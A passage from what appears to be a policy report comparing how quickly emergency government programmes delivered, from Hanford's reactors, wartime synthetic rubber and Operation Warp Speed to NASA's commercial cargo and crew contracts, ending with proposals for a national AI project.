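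DuPont charged a fee of one dollar because critics had called it a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and it didn't want to face that accusation again. It also gave up any patents from the work. In return, the government covered its losses and let it leave nine months after the war. DuPont could also keep paying its staff corporate salaries, 1.5 to 2.5 times what government engineers earned for similar work. The company doubted that its best managers would volunteer without that clause.

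### Building Hanford before the design was finished

DuPont had very little to base its design on. Fermi's reactor could run at 0.2 kilowatts, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the bomb project. DuPont designed each of its reactors for 250 megawatts, more than a million times as much. It also built a mid-sized reactor in Tennessee, but it started only in November 1943, too late to guide the main design.

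The project chose a site for its reactors before deciding how to cool them. Two DuPont engineers and an army officer toured the western states over Christmas week and recommended Hanford, in Washington State, by 2 January 1943. The army began acquiring the land on 9 February, and DuPont chose water cooling over helium a week later. Hanford suited either method because it lay beside the Columbia River.

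The engineers then "froze" the design one part at a time. Once they had settled the shielding design, for example, other teams could design or build around it while the control system was still undecided. Overlapping the work saves time, but every frozen part limits later choices, and a mistake can force builders to tear out finished work.

DuPont allowed for mistakes by adding spare capacity. Its manager Crawford Greenewalt insisted on several hundred extra fuel tubes in each reactor, although scientists in Chicago objected. They thought DuPont's engineers were generally too cautious, and the physicist Eugene Wigner estimated that the company had delayed the project by four months.

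The first reactor, B, started its chain reaction on 26 September 1944, slightly behind schedule. Within days the reaction faded and stopped. Staff traced the problem to xenon, a by-product that absorbs the neutrons a chain reaction needs. More fuel could overcome the effect, and DuPont could load it into the extra tubes. Adding those tubes as a precaution had annoyed the scientists, but it probably saved far more time than it took. At the end of November the reactor was still at about half power. Workers then connected some 400 more tubes to the cooling water, and the reactor reached full power on 4 February 1945.

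The National Park Service dates the start of work on the B Reactor to 7 June 1943, while Hanford Site's *B Reactor* gives October, perhaps referring to a later stage. Construction therefore took about 16 months by the first date or less than a year by the second. DuPont's signature date is the same in both cases.

DuPont built two more reactors to almost the same design and had both running by February 1945. The first reactor, B, had 70 emergency shutdowns in its first four months of operation. The second had 21, and the third had 8.

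Secrecy also sped up the project. Groves did not consult residents, the state government or Congress about a site half the size of Rhode Island. *Supplying the Nuclear Arsenal* says that by the 1980s, work that had taken two years would have needed at least ten, and attributes much of the difference to procedures since added to each decision.

The project sometimes slowed down for safety. DuPont had planned to put the mid-sized reactor near Chicago, where 8,750 people lived within five miles. After a physicist advised that an accident could spread lethal radiation that far, the company moved it to Tennessee, even though this meant losing two months of testing time. Even so, weapons planners in the 1960s considered the oldest reactors, which DuPont had built in a hurry, increasingly risky to run.

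### Several ways to make bomb material

In May 1942, government reviewers considered four ways of making bomb material, three for separating a rare form of uranium and one for producing plutonium. They found that no method was clearly ahead and recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible, according to the Department of Energy. In November, officials cancelled one of the uranium methods, the centrifuge, and decided to take the other three straight to full scale without pilot plants, though they later chose an intermediate size for one. President Roosevelt approved the plan on 28 December, and the programme eventually cost more than $2 billion.

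The benefit of backing several methods is easy to calculate if their failures are independent:

chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is each method's chance of working in time and n is the number of methods. If each method has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one of three works is 87.5%. This assumes that the methods fail independently, which is rarely true in practice. All the methods at this stage needed scarce engineers and building materials, so a shortage could have delayed them all.

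For the same reason, Groves did not back every proposal. In August 1943, a committee recommended building a series of heavy-water reactors as insurance in case the Hanford design failed. DuPont argued that building them would take staff away from Hanford, and Groves approved only one small experimental reactor.

### Synthetic rubber from government-owned plants

By April 1942, Japan had cut off almost all US supplies of natural rubber. The army could not do without it, since a single tank needed a ton, according to American Affairs. The economist Alexander Field argues that many people had foreseen the danger and that the country could have prepared by stockpiling rubber or making synthetic rubber earlier. He blames Jesse Jones, who ran the government's lending agencies, for moving slowly.

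Chemists already knew how to make a suitable synthetic rubber, but making it on an industrial scale was difficult. The main American type, GR-S, was equivalent to Germany's Buna-S, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008).

Standard Oil and the tyre makers Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and US Rubber agreed to share their patents and trade secrets through a government body, the Rubber Reserve Company, according to the Polymer Science Learning Center. An engineer at Goodyear could then use an improvement from Firestone without waiting to negotiate a licence. In March 1942, the companies and the government also agreed on a common recipe for synthetic rubber, which let them build several plants to make the same product.

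The government owned the synthetic rubber plants, while companies with the relevant expertise designed, built and ran them. Private investors had good reason to avoid such plants, because cheap natural rubber would probably return after the war. Public ownership removed that risk for them. The programme built 51 plants for about a third of the cost of the Manhattan Project.

| Year | Output or other progress |
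|---|---|
| 1941 | About 230 tons of synthetic rubber |
| 1942 | 3,271 long tons of GR-S by the middle of the year |
| 1943 | First large plants open; the one at Institute, West Virginia, makes a million pounds of rubber by 31 May |
| 1944 | Three of the largest plants for butadiene, the main ingredient, start production |
| 1945 | 756,000 long tons of GR-S |

The Institute plant's first million pounds came to only about 450 long tons, at 2,240 pounds each. American Affairs puts 1945 output at over a million tons, though that figure may include other types of synthetic rubber. By either figure, most of the growth came after early 1943, at least a year after the government and companies had agreed on the recipe.

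The government backed two ways of making butadiene, from petroleum and from alcohol. Oil companies preferred petroleum, but alcohol was quicker. All three big alcohol plants opened in 1943 and produced far more than their rated capacity. The three largest petroleum plants started only in 1944 and consistently produced less than their rated capacity, according to a passage from Field in Conversable Economist's *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good* (2026).

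Alcohol was also much more expensive. Time magazine reported during the war that the corn needed to make a pound of rubber cost 14 cents, while the gasoline needed cost at most one cent. A government looking only at cost would have chosen petroleum and waited longer for most of its rubber.

Buna-S sold for 36 cents a pound, compared with a peacetime average of about 10 cents for natural rubber, and manufacturers had to blend it with natural rubber in almost all products. The Rubber Survey Committee, which reviewed the shortage for Roosevelt under the financier Bernard Baruch, had planned for 845,000 tons of Buna-S a year. Output in 1945 was about 89% of that goal, if both figures are in long tons. The committee had also warned that the programme would need assured priority for building materials to succeed on time.

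### What the 210 days to a vaccine leave out

President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments, on 15 May 2020. On 11 December, the Food and Drug Administration authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech for emergency use. Vaccinations outside trials began three days later.

Much of the scientific work came before May. The vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), which gives cells instructions for making a protein. Researchers had spent decades learning how to deliver mRNA into cells without setting off a harmful immune reaction. They had also learned from work on related coronaviruses which protein to target and how to keep it in the right shape. They could therefore design vaccines within days of seeing the new virus's genome in January 2020. The American company Moderna began testing its mRNA vaccine in people on 16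 March, 60 days before Trump's announcement. The first authorisation came 11 months after the genome was published.

Pfizer declined federal money for development, so Operation Warp Speed did not fund the development of the first vaccine it delivered. In July, however, the government signed a contract to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Having a guaranteed buyer made it safer for Pfizer to spend its own money. Moderna accepted federal money for both development and production.

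An advance purchase leaves the company with the risk that its vaccine fails. Manufacturing at risk means making doses before anyone knows whether the vaccine works, and whoever paid for them loses the money if it doesn't. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on early production of a vaccine with a 50% chance of success, and this makes doses available six months sooner if the vaccine works. The expected waste is $500 million and the expected gain is three months. Early production is worthwhile if having the vaccine a month sooner is worth more than about $167 million, which it almost certainly is for a large country in a pandemic.

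The programme chose to support six vaccines that worked in different ways, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). If each had a 30% chance of success, the formula above would give an 88% chance that at least one succeeded. Using different technologies makes the formula more realistic, since a flaw in one type of vaccine need not affect the others. Companies also overlapped some phases of their human trials, and ran some alongside animal studies. This increased their financial risk, because a bad result could make the next phase worthless after it had started.

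### Priority orders and a contract intermediary

Vaccine makers needed bags, filters and chemicals that companies around the world were also trying to buy. They told GAO they were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that had typically been ready to ship within a week, the news site HSToday reported. By December 2020, officials had used the Defense Production Act to put priority ratings on 18 of the vaccine companies' supply contracts, which required suppliers to fill those orders before others.

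A priority rating moves one customer up the queue without producing more filters, so other medicine makers may wait longer. The government therefore also paid to expand production. GAO's *Defense Production Act* counted 43 contracts and agreements for COVID-19 medical supplies that either carried priority ratings or funded expansion. Their initial value was about $3.9 billion.

For some of the largest vaccine deals, including Pfizer's, the government used Advanced Technology International, a company that manages a consortium of defence suppliers. The consortium already had an agreement with the government, so officials could add a vaccine project to it instead of setting up a new one. As with the Pentagon's other consortium deals, it could be hard to tell from the records which company was doing the work.

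Production was slower than authorisation. It fell short of its January 2021 target, according to GAO findings reported by RAPS, an organisation for regulatory specialists. By then the Army Corps of Engineers was overseeing construction to expand the factories.

### Failed vaccine production at Emergent

In May 2020, the government gave the drug manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions a $628 million contract, according to Good Morning America. Emergent's Baltimore factory was meant to help produce vaccines for Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca. In June, inspectors from Johnson & Johnson and Operation Warp Speed found poor conditions there, including problems with mould, disinfection and staff training. Further audits in July and September raised critical concerns.

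The factory kept producing, but contamination and equipment failures ruined 15 batches between September and December 2020, equivalent to about 61.2 million doses, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House of Representatives panel. Emergent's senior director of quality control wrote "Our risk is high!" in an email from the period and admitted that the company did not fully comply with the standards.

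Another contamination incident followed in February 2021. A staff report from House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) put the total at nearly 400 million destroyed doses. Fierce Pharma's *Emergent destroyed up to 400M COVID-19 vaccines, far more than previously known* reported that Emergent disputed that number and said it had been open with regulators. The Democrats had a political interest in the result because they were investigating a contract from a Republican administration, but they based much of their case on Emergent's own documents and on earlier inspections.

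Manufacturing at risk means accepting that some vaccines will fail in trials. Emergent's losses were different, because Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's vaccines worked, and inspectors had reported the factory's problems months before most of the losses. The government could have kept the contract and insisted on repairs before production began. Repairs would have taken time, but the contaminated doses did not speed up vaccination. The programme could continue despite the failure because Pfizer and Moderna did not depend on Emergent's Baltimore factory.

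### Britain's priority lane

In spring 2020, British hospitals were short of gowns, masks and other personal protective equipment. The government had stockpiled for an influenza pandemic and lacked some of the equipment staff needed. It dropped normal competitive tenders for many purchases and set up a "High-Priority Lane" for supply offers referred by ministers, members of parliament and senior officials.

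Civil Service World's *PPE suppliers referred by ministers and civil servants marked 'high priority'* reported that companies in the high-priority lane were 14 times more likely to win a contract than others, citing an investigation by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending. This doesn't prove favouritism, because referred companies may have made better offers. But the auditors also found that officials had not properly recorded why they chose some suppliers or how they dealt with possible conflicts of interest, so nobody could properly check whether the best offers had won. Local Government Lawyer's *Spending watchdog hits out at lack of transparency and inadequate documentation* reported that officials also awarded some contracts after the work had begun and published many contracts late.

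According to a UK Parliament committee, the health department spent over £12 billion on PPE in 2020–21 and wrote off about £9 billion, including £4 billion of equipment that the health service could not use. Some of the stock would have lost value even if every supplier, in the high-priority lane or outside it, had been honest and competent, because the government bought at the height of a global shortage.

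Officials argued that they had faced an unprecedented emergency. The UK government's *Statement on government procurement following this week's NAO report* pointed out that demand far exceeded global supply and that doctors' representatives had called urgently for protection. The National Audit Office's *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* acknowledged a huge effort to increase supply. The auditors' 2022 review counted 6.6 billion items that had passed quality checks for use in health and social care.

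The emergency was a good reason to skip months of tendering, but a weaker reason to sort offers by who had referred them, since a minister's contact is not necessarily better at making gowns. It also doesn't excuse the missing records, because officials could have written a short note on each choice without delaying deliveries. Those notes would have protected honest officials when questions came later.

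### Replicator's missing thousands

In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months, mainly to deter China. The drones were meant to be cheap enough that commanders would accept losing them. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office for commercial technology, ran the programme.

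The military had received hundreds by the August 2025 deadline, according to current and former officials cited by DefenseScoop (2025). The exact number is secret. Responsible Statecraft reported that the Congressional Research Service also concluded that hundreds, not thousands, had arrived.

Some officials considered the programme a success. Its former director, T.S. Allen, said it had been on track when he left a few months before the deadline (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon had also put thousands more drones on contract. Those drones had reached the signature milestone used here but not first use, and the original goal was to field them.

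DroneXL's *Pentagon AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks* (2025), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, attributes the programme's setbacks to technical failures and poor purchasing decisions. Several chosen systems failed repeatedly in tests. The Pentagon moved the programme to a new group to speed it up before a 2027 deadline.

Supporters say Replicator's more important achievement was changing how the Pentagon buys new technology, according to The Washington Times (2025). A later programme, Drone Dominance, offers some evidence for this. After a competition that ended in March 2026, the Pentagon ordered 22,320 small attack drones, which pilots steer through an onboard camera. By 25 August, 11 companies had delivered 13,440 of them, about 60%, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). That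 is many times more than Replicator delivered in two years, although these drones are simpler than the autonomous systems planned for Replicator.

The new programme still missed its deadline of four and a half months. After more than five months, only three of the companies had delivered everything. The main problem seems to have been a shortage of components, which faster contracting could not fix.

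## How quickly did space partnerships deliver?

NASA, the US civil space agency, signed its first agreement with SpaceX for a cargo spacecraft in August 2006, and the spacecraft reached the International Space Station 69 months later. A second company, Orbital Sciences, took 67 months. NASA then hired SpaceX and Boeing to start carrying astronauts by 2017. SpaceX was ready in 2020, but Boeing will probably not be ready before 2027. Fixed prices made the companies pay for many of these delays but did not prevent them.

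### Paying for milestones instead of costs

For most of its history, NASA specified a spacecraft in detail, paid a company's costs plus a fee and owned the result. The cargo programme it started in 2006, Commercial Orbital Transportation Services, worked differently. Hackler (2014), in *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services*, NASA's own history of the programme, describes the main terms:

- NASA paid a fixed sum for each milestone a company completed, and the company paid for any overrun.
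- Companies had to contribute their own or their investors' money.
- Companies owned the spacecraft, kept most rights to the designs and could sell flights to other customers.
- NASA set goals, such as the weight of cargo per year, and left most of the design to the companies.

NASA also expected to buy regular deliveries from successful companies, but it did not commit to that until December 2008.

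The legal basis was a 1958 clause that made NASA the first agency able to sign "other transactions", the type of agreement the Pentagon now uses with AI companies. NASA published its call for proposals on 18 January 2006 and signed 212 days later. That is almost exactly the Pentagon's more recent median for stand-alone contracts of $50 million to $250 million, so the NASA agreements were not obviously quicker to sign. A second competition took 120 days because NASA reused most of the documents and reviewers.

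NASA made most of the payments long before any delivery. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) Program Lessons Learned* (Lindenmoyer, Horkachuck and colleagues, 2013) lists SpaceX's 22 original milestones, worth $278 million. SpaceX earned $23.1 million for a project management plan and $10 million for each of three fundraising rounds. It earned only $5 million for each of the three demonstration flights, so about 95% of the money did not depend on a successful flight. By the end of September 2008, NASA had spent $290.1 million on the whole programme, according to GAO, and SpaceX's cargo rocket had not yet flown.

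Early payments help a young company pay its engineers, but they protect the government less than the phrase "payment by results" suggests. NASA got more protection from its right to stop when a company missed a milestone, and from the company's own stake in the project. NASA also gave up some knowledge of the work. The House Science Committee (2011) reported that senior officials had told its staff they got less detail from companies than expected.

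Apollo, the programme that first landed people on the Moon, relied on public money and close government control. President Kennedy proposed the goal to Congress on 25 May 1961, and two astronauts landed on 20 July 1969, a little over eight years later. NASA's budget peaked at about 4.4% of federal spending in 1966, and the agency mostly paid contractors their costs plus a fee. This funding let NASA develop rockets, spacecraft and launch sites at the same time without waiting for investors. A fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, and NASA flew no crews for more than 20 months afterwards. NASA's later commercial cargo programme started with $500 million over five years.

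### Six years to regular cargo deliveries

| | SpaceX | Orbital Sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Development agreement | 18 August 2006, $278 million | 19 February 2008, $170 million |
| Contract for regular deliveries | 23 December 2008, $1.6 billion for 12 flights | 23 December 2008, $1.9 billion for 8 flights |
| Rocket's first flight | 4 June 2010 | 21 April 2013 |
| First cargo at the station | 25 May 2012 | 29 September 2013 |
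| First regular delivery | October 2012 | January 2014 |
| NASA's final development payments | $396 million | $288 million |
| Company's own spending | About $454 million | About $590 million |

Neither company was close to its original schedule. GAO's *Commercial Launch Vehicles* (2011) put SpaceX's first demonstration flight, in December 2010, at 18 months late. SpaceNews reported that the company had originally proposed September 2008 and later told NASA to expect June 2009. The flight was therefore 18 months behind the revised date and 27 months behind the original one.

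NASA saved some time by letting SpaceX combine its second and third demonstrations in one flight, provided the company could still fly the third separately if the combined flight fell short. As the Dragon capsule approached the station, reflections from a Japanese module interfered with its sensors. SpaceX's programmers narrowed the sensors' field of view and sent new software to the capsule, which docked the same day.

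The fixed sums also grew. NASA's Space Shuttle, which had carried much of the station's cargo, was about to retire, and officials described the two companies as "too important to fail". Congress authorised another $300 million in 2010, and NASA added $118 million to each agreement, raising SpaceX's development payments by 42% and Orbital's by 69%. The extra money paid for new tests and equipment, not for the companies' overruns, and Lindenmoyer and colleagues say it contributed directly to Dragon's success at the first attempt. Still, NASA was in a poor position to refuse more money because it had no alternative to the two companies.

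SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket still cost less to develop than a NASA cost model had estimated. Hackler gives the actual cost as about $400 million, while the model's estimates ranged from $443 million to about $4 billion, depending on the assumptions. The claim that SpaceX did it for a tenth of the price uses the highest estimate.

NASA soon needed both suppliers. An Orbital rocket exploded in October 2014 and a Falcon 9 broke up in June 2015, each carrying cargo for the station. Russian and Japanese spacecraft kept the crew supplied until Orbital flew again that December, on a rocket it had bought from another company. Orbital's own rocket used Russian engines and a Ukrainian first stage, and it stopped flying in that form in 2023. Northrop Grumman, which had bought Orbital's successor, now launches its cargo craft on the Falcon 9. *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*, an overview by NASA's inspector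 general, points out that this leaves both American cargo craft dependent on SpaceX's rocket. NASA gave a third craft, Sierra Space's Dream Chaser, a share of the deliveries in 2016, but it is late and its first flight date is uncertain.

### How NASA replaced Rocketplane Kistler

NASA's other original partner, Rocketplane Kistler, seemed to have a head start because its predecessor had finished 75% of the hardware and 85% of the design for a reusable rocket, the K-1, by 2004. But the predecessor had filed for bankruptcy with debts of over $600 million, and a new owner had bought it only about six weeks before proposals were due. Scott Horowitz, the NASA official who made the choice, considered this financial uncertainty a smaller risk than the complicated design proposed by a rival, SpaceDev.

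NASA limited the risk by making fundraising a milestone. The company raised its first $40 million about a month late. Its bank then advised it to raise the rest all at once, and NASA agreed to a new milestone of $500 million by May 2007. By July, the company had found only $300 million.

NASA ended its agreement with Rocketplane Kistler on 18 October 2007, 14 months after signing it, having paid $32.1 million of a possible $207 million. It opened a new competition four days later and signed with Orbital 124 days after ending the agreement. Orbital could pay its share from its own funds, which mattered a great deal to officials who had just watched Rocketplane Kistler run out of investors.

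Rocketplane Kistler blamed NASA for not promising to buy flights. The company had no assured customer to show investors, and in April 2007 NASA extended its contract with the Russian space agency by $719 million, which suggested that it would not need American deliveries soon. The start of the US mortgage crisis that summer probably made raising money harder. NASA's programme managers largely agreed that the lack of a purchase commitment was a problem, and later advised the agency not to expect companies to raise money in financial markets without one.

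However, SpaceX and Orbital had signed on the same terms. The promise seems to matter most to a company that depends on outside investors, and it also has drawbacks. When NASA signed the delivery contracts in December 2008, the Falcon 9 was 17 months from its first flight, and prices had risen well above the companies' original proposals. Waiting until both craft were proven would have given NASA better information, but production times would have left a gap of 18 to 24 months before regular deliveries.

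NASA also gave five unsuccessful applicants technical advice but no money. Three withdrew in 2008. One of the three, SpaceHab, explained that it could not meet its milestones with internal funding alone.

### Two companies, one crew programme

In September 2014, NASA awarded fixed-price contracts to SpaceX and Boeing to finish and operate spacecraft to carry astronauts. The two companies had the same customer, contract type and deadline, which makes them the best comparison in the space programmes.

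| | SpaceX Crew Dragon | Boeing Starliner |
|---|---|---|
| Original contract | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Promised date for a certified spacecraft | By 2017 | By 2017 |
| First crewed flight | 30 May 2020 | 5 June 2024 |
| NASA certification | 2020 | 2027 at the earliest |
| Estimated price per seat in 2019 | $55 million | $90 million |
| Crewed missions by June 2026 | 12 | One test flight, which returned without its crew |

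The contracts, deadlines and certification dates come from the inspector general's overview and from NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, which summarizes a June 2026 audit. Fox Business's *NASA warned of safety risks in delayed private crew launches* gives the seat prices. For comparison, NASA paid up to $90 million for a seat on Russia's Soyuz.

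SpaceX's first crewed flight came 68 months after the contract, almost the same time its cargo craft had taken. But NASA had already been paying both companies for development work. The crewed flight came 109 months after SpaceX's $75 million crew award in April 2011.

Some of the delay came before 2014. NASA had hoped for routine flights by 2015. *Budget constraints and technical challenges delay commercial crew*, a Behind the Black blog post on a 2016 audit, attributes much of the slip to Congress's underfunding in the early years. For fiscal year 2012, Congress provided about $406 million of the $850 million requested. NASA OIG had also warned in 2013 that NASA needed to give the companies timely guidance on certification, its process for accepting a spacecraft as safe enough for astronauts. If guidance comes late, a company may have to redesign parts it has already built.

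By 2016 funding had improved, and technical faults had become the main obstacle. A SpaceX Crew Dragon exploded during a ground test in April 2019, and Boeing had trouble with helium leaks, thrusters and parachutes. Both companies had faced the same budget shortages, so congressional funding cannot explain why Boeing fell four years behind SpaceX.

### Why Boeing fell behind

The auditors concluded that NASA was overconfident in Boeing because the company had long experience of spaceflight and was using some components that had already flown. Officials therefore accepted an unrealistic schedule. They also did not use their contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulators, so they never fully analysed the failures in simulations.

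Starliner's test flight in June 2024 was supposed to last 8 to 14 days. Its thrusters failed during the approach to the station, and NASA kept it there while engineers investigated. It returned without its crew after 93 days in space, according to Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*. The two astronauts returned on a Crew Dragon in March 2025. Nobody died, but NASA now classes the flight as a Type A mishap, the same category as the Challenger and Columbia disasters, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

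NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that investigators faulted Boeing for allowing the propulsion system to operate outside its tested limits, and NASA for a "limited-touch" approach that left the agency without the knowledge to certify a spacecraft for people. Light oversight had worked for cargo, where the worst likely result was a lost shipment. The investigators also found that the wish to keep two different crew vehicles had influenced discussions of risk, sometimes at the expense of safety. A second supplier is useful only if the buyer is willing to ground that supplier's vehicle when it may be unsafe.

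NASA has also paid more than the original fixed prices. The two contracts are now worth over $8 billion, up from $6.8 billion in 2014. For example, NASA agreed to pay Boeing an extra $287.2 million for more flexible scheduling, and the auditors called $187 million of that unnecessary. Boeing replied that it had cut the lead time to launch by two-thirds for a price increase of only 5%, according to SpaceNews. Given what followed, NASA got little use out of that flexibility. In June 2026 the auditors questioned another $127.9 million, paid partly for flights that might never happen. They recommended withholding payments for the third regular Starliner mission until NASA had certified the craft, according to Behind the Black's *NASA’s IG*.

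It is unclear when Starliner will fly again. In February 2026, NASA managers were aiming for an uncrewed flight in April or later and reported great progress in fixing the faults, according to The Space Review. But *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* reports that the helium leaks and thruster failures were still unresolved in March. The next mission will carry only cargo. NASA plans to stop using the International Space Station around 2030, so even if Starliner is certified in 2027, Boeing would have only about three years to fly missions there.

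### The lunar lander and its lawsuit

In April 2021, NASA chose SpaceX to build a spacecraft to land astronauts on the Moon, at a fixed price of $2.89 billion. NASA had hoped to choose two companies, but Congress had provided only about a quarter of the money it requested for landers that year. The losing bidders, Blue Origin and Dynetics, protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). After GAO rejected their protests, Blue Origin sued.

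| Date in 2021 | Event | Days since award |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | NASA selects SpaceX | 0 |
| 26 April | The losing bidders protest | 10 |
| 30 April | NASA suspends the contract | 14 |
| 30 July | GAO rejects the protests | 105 |
| 13 August | Blue Origin sues | 119 |
| 19 August | NASA agrees to pause work again | 125 |
| 4 November | The court rules against Blue Origin | 202 |

The two pauses add up to 168 days. The project lost less time than that because SpaceX kept building and testing its Starship rocket with its own money. However, the company's engineers could not work with NASA's on the lander. After the ruling, NASA said it had lost nearly seven months and moved the landing from 2024 to 2025 at the earliest.

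In February 2026, NASA reorganised Artemis, its Moon programme, turning the mission that was supposed to make the first landing into a test in Earth orbit in 2027 and planning the landing for 2028. NASA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2026 Audit Reports* adds that the agency cancelled or repurposed some of the programme's systems. A landing in 2028 would be about four years later than NASA planned when it chose SpaceX, and the seven months of litigation account for only about a seventh of that delay. SpaceX still has to show that it can refuel Starship in orbit, which nobody has done with a spacecraft of this size, and land one on the Moon without a crew.

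The prices have changed much less than the dates. SpaceX's lander contract had grown by 6% and Blue Origin's by less than 1%, according to New Space Economy's account of a March 2026 audit. NASA added Blue Origin in 2023 under a $3.4 billion contract, which gave it the second supplier it could not afford at first.

Even if the 2028 date holds, SpaceX will have taken at least 80 months from selection to landing. Grumman, which built Apollo's lunar module, also took 80 months. SpaceX's craft is far larger and its budget much smaller, but the company could draw on half a century of newer technology.

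### Military satellites every two years

The Pentagon set up the Space Development Agency in 2019 to buy small satellites that relay military data and track missiles. The agency orders them in batches, called tranches, and plans to start launching a new batch every two years. If a technology isn't ready by the design deadline for one batch, it can wait for the next. This removes the need to hold up a launch for one more improvement, a common cause of delay in satellite programmes.

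| Batch | Satellites | Planned first launch | Actual first launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tranche 0 | 27 | September 2022 | 2 April 2023 |
| Tranche 1 | More than 150 | September 2024 | 10 September 2025 |

The gap between the two batches was 29 months instead of 24, which is still quick for military satellites. York Space Systems received its first order in August 2020 and had satellites in orbit 31 months later. Competition also helped lower the price. York charged about $94 million for ten satellites, while Lockheed Martin charged about $188 million for ten that do a similar job.

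Laser terminals and encryption devices were among the parts that arrived late. Ordering from several satellite makers gave limited protection against such delays, because the makers needed parts from the same few suppliers. Tranche 2 was due to start launching in September 2026, and a delay as long as the previous one would move the first launch to September 2027.

Satellites can reach orbit before they work as planned. The Space Development Agency's network is supposed to pass data between satellites by laser so that it reaches troops within seconds. GAO reviewed the first batch in February 2025, a year after the last of those satellites had launched. One of the four manufacturers had demonstrated three of eight planned laser capabilities, another had demonstrated one, and the other two had demonstrated none. The Space Development Agency was already buying hundreds more satellites that depended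 on the same technology.

The agency had always described Tranche 0 as a demonstration, and it produced some useful results, including sending data from orbit in November 2023 over Link 16, a radio network that NATO aircraft and ships already use. But a two-year cycle works as intended only if engineers learn from one batch before they settle the design of the next. In January 2026, GAO reported that military commands lacked a clear idea of what the missile-tracking satellites would provide and when. Launch dates will mainly measure how fast the agency buys and builds satellites until those commands can rely on the data.

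### Fixed prices, experience and second suppliers

A fixed-price contract makes the company pay for delays but does not help it go faster. When Starliner failed to reach the station on an uncrewed test in 2019, Boeing paid for a second attempt and recorded a $410 million charge. It has since recorded total losses of more than $2 billion on the programme. Taxpayers would have paid much of that under a contract that reimbursed Boeing's costs.

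Companies can also withdraw from fixed-price contracts. Collins Aerospace won one for new spacesuits in 2022 and withdrew in 2024, leaving NASA with a single supplier, Axiom Space. A company that expects to lose money has little reason to stay unless it hopes for later sales or fears for its reputation. Boeing has stayed so far, but the risk of losing a supplier is greatest when the work is as new as DuPont's reactors were.

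Technical maturity seems to matter more than the type of contract, but it is easy to misjudge. The K-1 was largely designed, and Boeing had decades of experience and a reliable rocket, but neither the K-1 nor Boeing's complete system had flown. SpaceX based its crew capsule on a cargo capsule that had been visiting the station since 2012, so it had found and fixed many faults on uncrewed flights. Governments can arrange this sequence by buying the less dangerous service first.

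The crew programme also offers strong evidence for funding a second supplier. If NASA had chosen only Boeing, the more experienced company, in 2014, it would have had no American craft for its astronauts throughout this period. Choosing only SpaceX would have saved much of the $4.2 billion NASA promised Boeing, but NASA had no reliable way of knowing in advance which company would succeed, so it needed to pay for both despite the expense.

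It is less clear how far these programmes prove the value of the commercial model itself, because SpaceX accounts for most of the success and might have done well under other contracts. Orbital's cargo craft is the main evidence that a different company could deliver on the same terms, but it now launches on a SpaceX rocket.

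## How quickly could an emergency national AI project be formed?

The US government could probably give more of its staff access to existing AI models within a few months of deciding to. A project that merged the leading companies' researchers and chips would take roughly ten months to three years to start work and would almost certainly require a new law. These are estimates, because nobody has tried such a merger. By the start of December 2026, the government had a voluntary accord with AI companies and a task force to coordinate policy, but no government-led project to build frontier models.

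### What people have proposed

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made an AI project its top recommendation. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) quotes the commission's call to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but it roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The commission also wanted AI, cloud and data centre companies to get multiyear contracts and the military's top priority rating for their supplies. Companies would therefore have done most of the work, with public money.

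In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. This could happen without outright nationalisation. The government might form a joint venture with AI and cloud companies, or the companies might merge under official pressure. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site.

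The economist Sebastien Laye prefers Operation Warp Speed as a model. His Washington Examiner article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) describes a workshop where six forecasters and five policy experts discussed the government's role. They doubted that the government could manage AI development directly, since companies employ most of the leading researchers, but thought it should help protect the companies from spies. Laye also wants the government to set definitions and tests, coordinate computing and fund a few ambitious projects. He is "certain" that within a year this would produce an automated researcher able to compress ten years of AI progress into one, but he gives no evidence for that date.

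An allied project would share cost and control among friendly governments. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) draws on the example of Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites. Its founding governments signed interim agreements in August 1964 and its first satellite reached orbit the following April, but the permanent agreements took effect only in 1973. Interim terms could likewise let an AI project begin before its members agreed on voting rules. But each government that pays also adds its own budget process, and this has already slowed the EU's gigafactories.

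Washington could also take control gradually, as *Soft Nationalization* (2024), a paper from another research group, Convergence Analysis, describes. Officials would use one measure at a time, such as security requirements, export rules, shareholdings or contract terms, while the companies stayed in private hands. The government's stake in Intel and its ban on Anthropic show that it is willing to use such measures, though neither gave it control of a frontier model. This approach could start within days because officials already have many of the powers, but it has no obvious end date.

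### How much computing could a national project gather?

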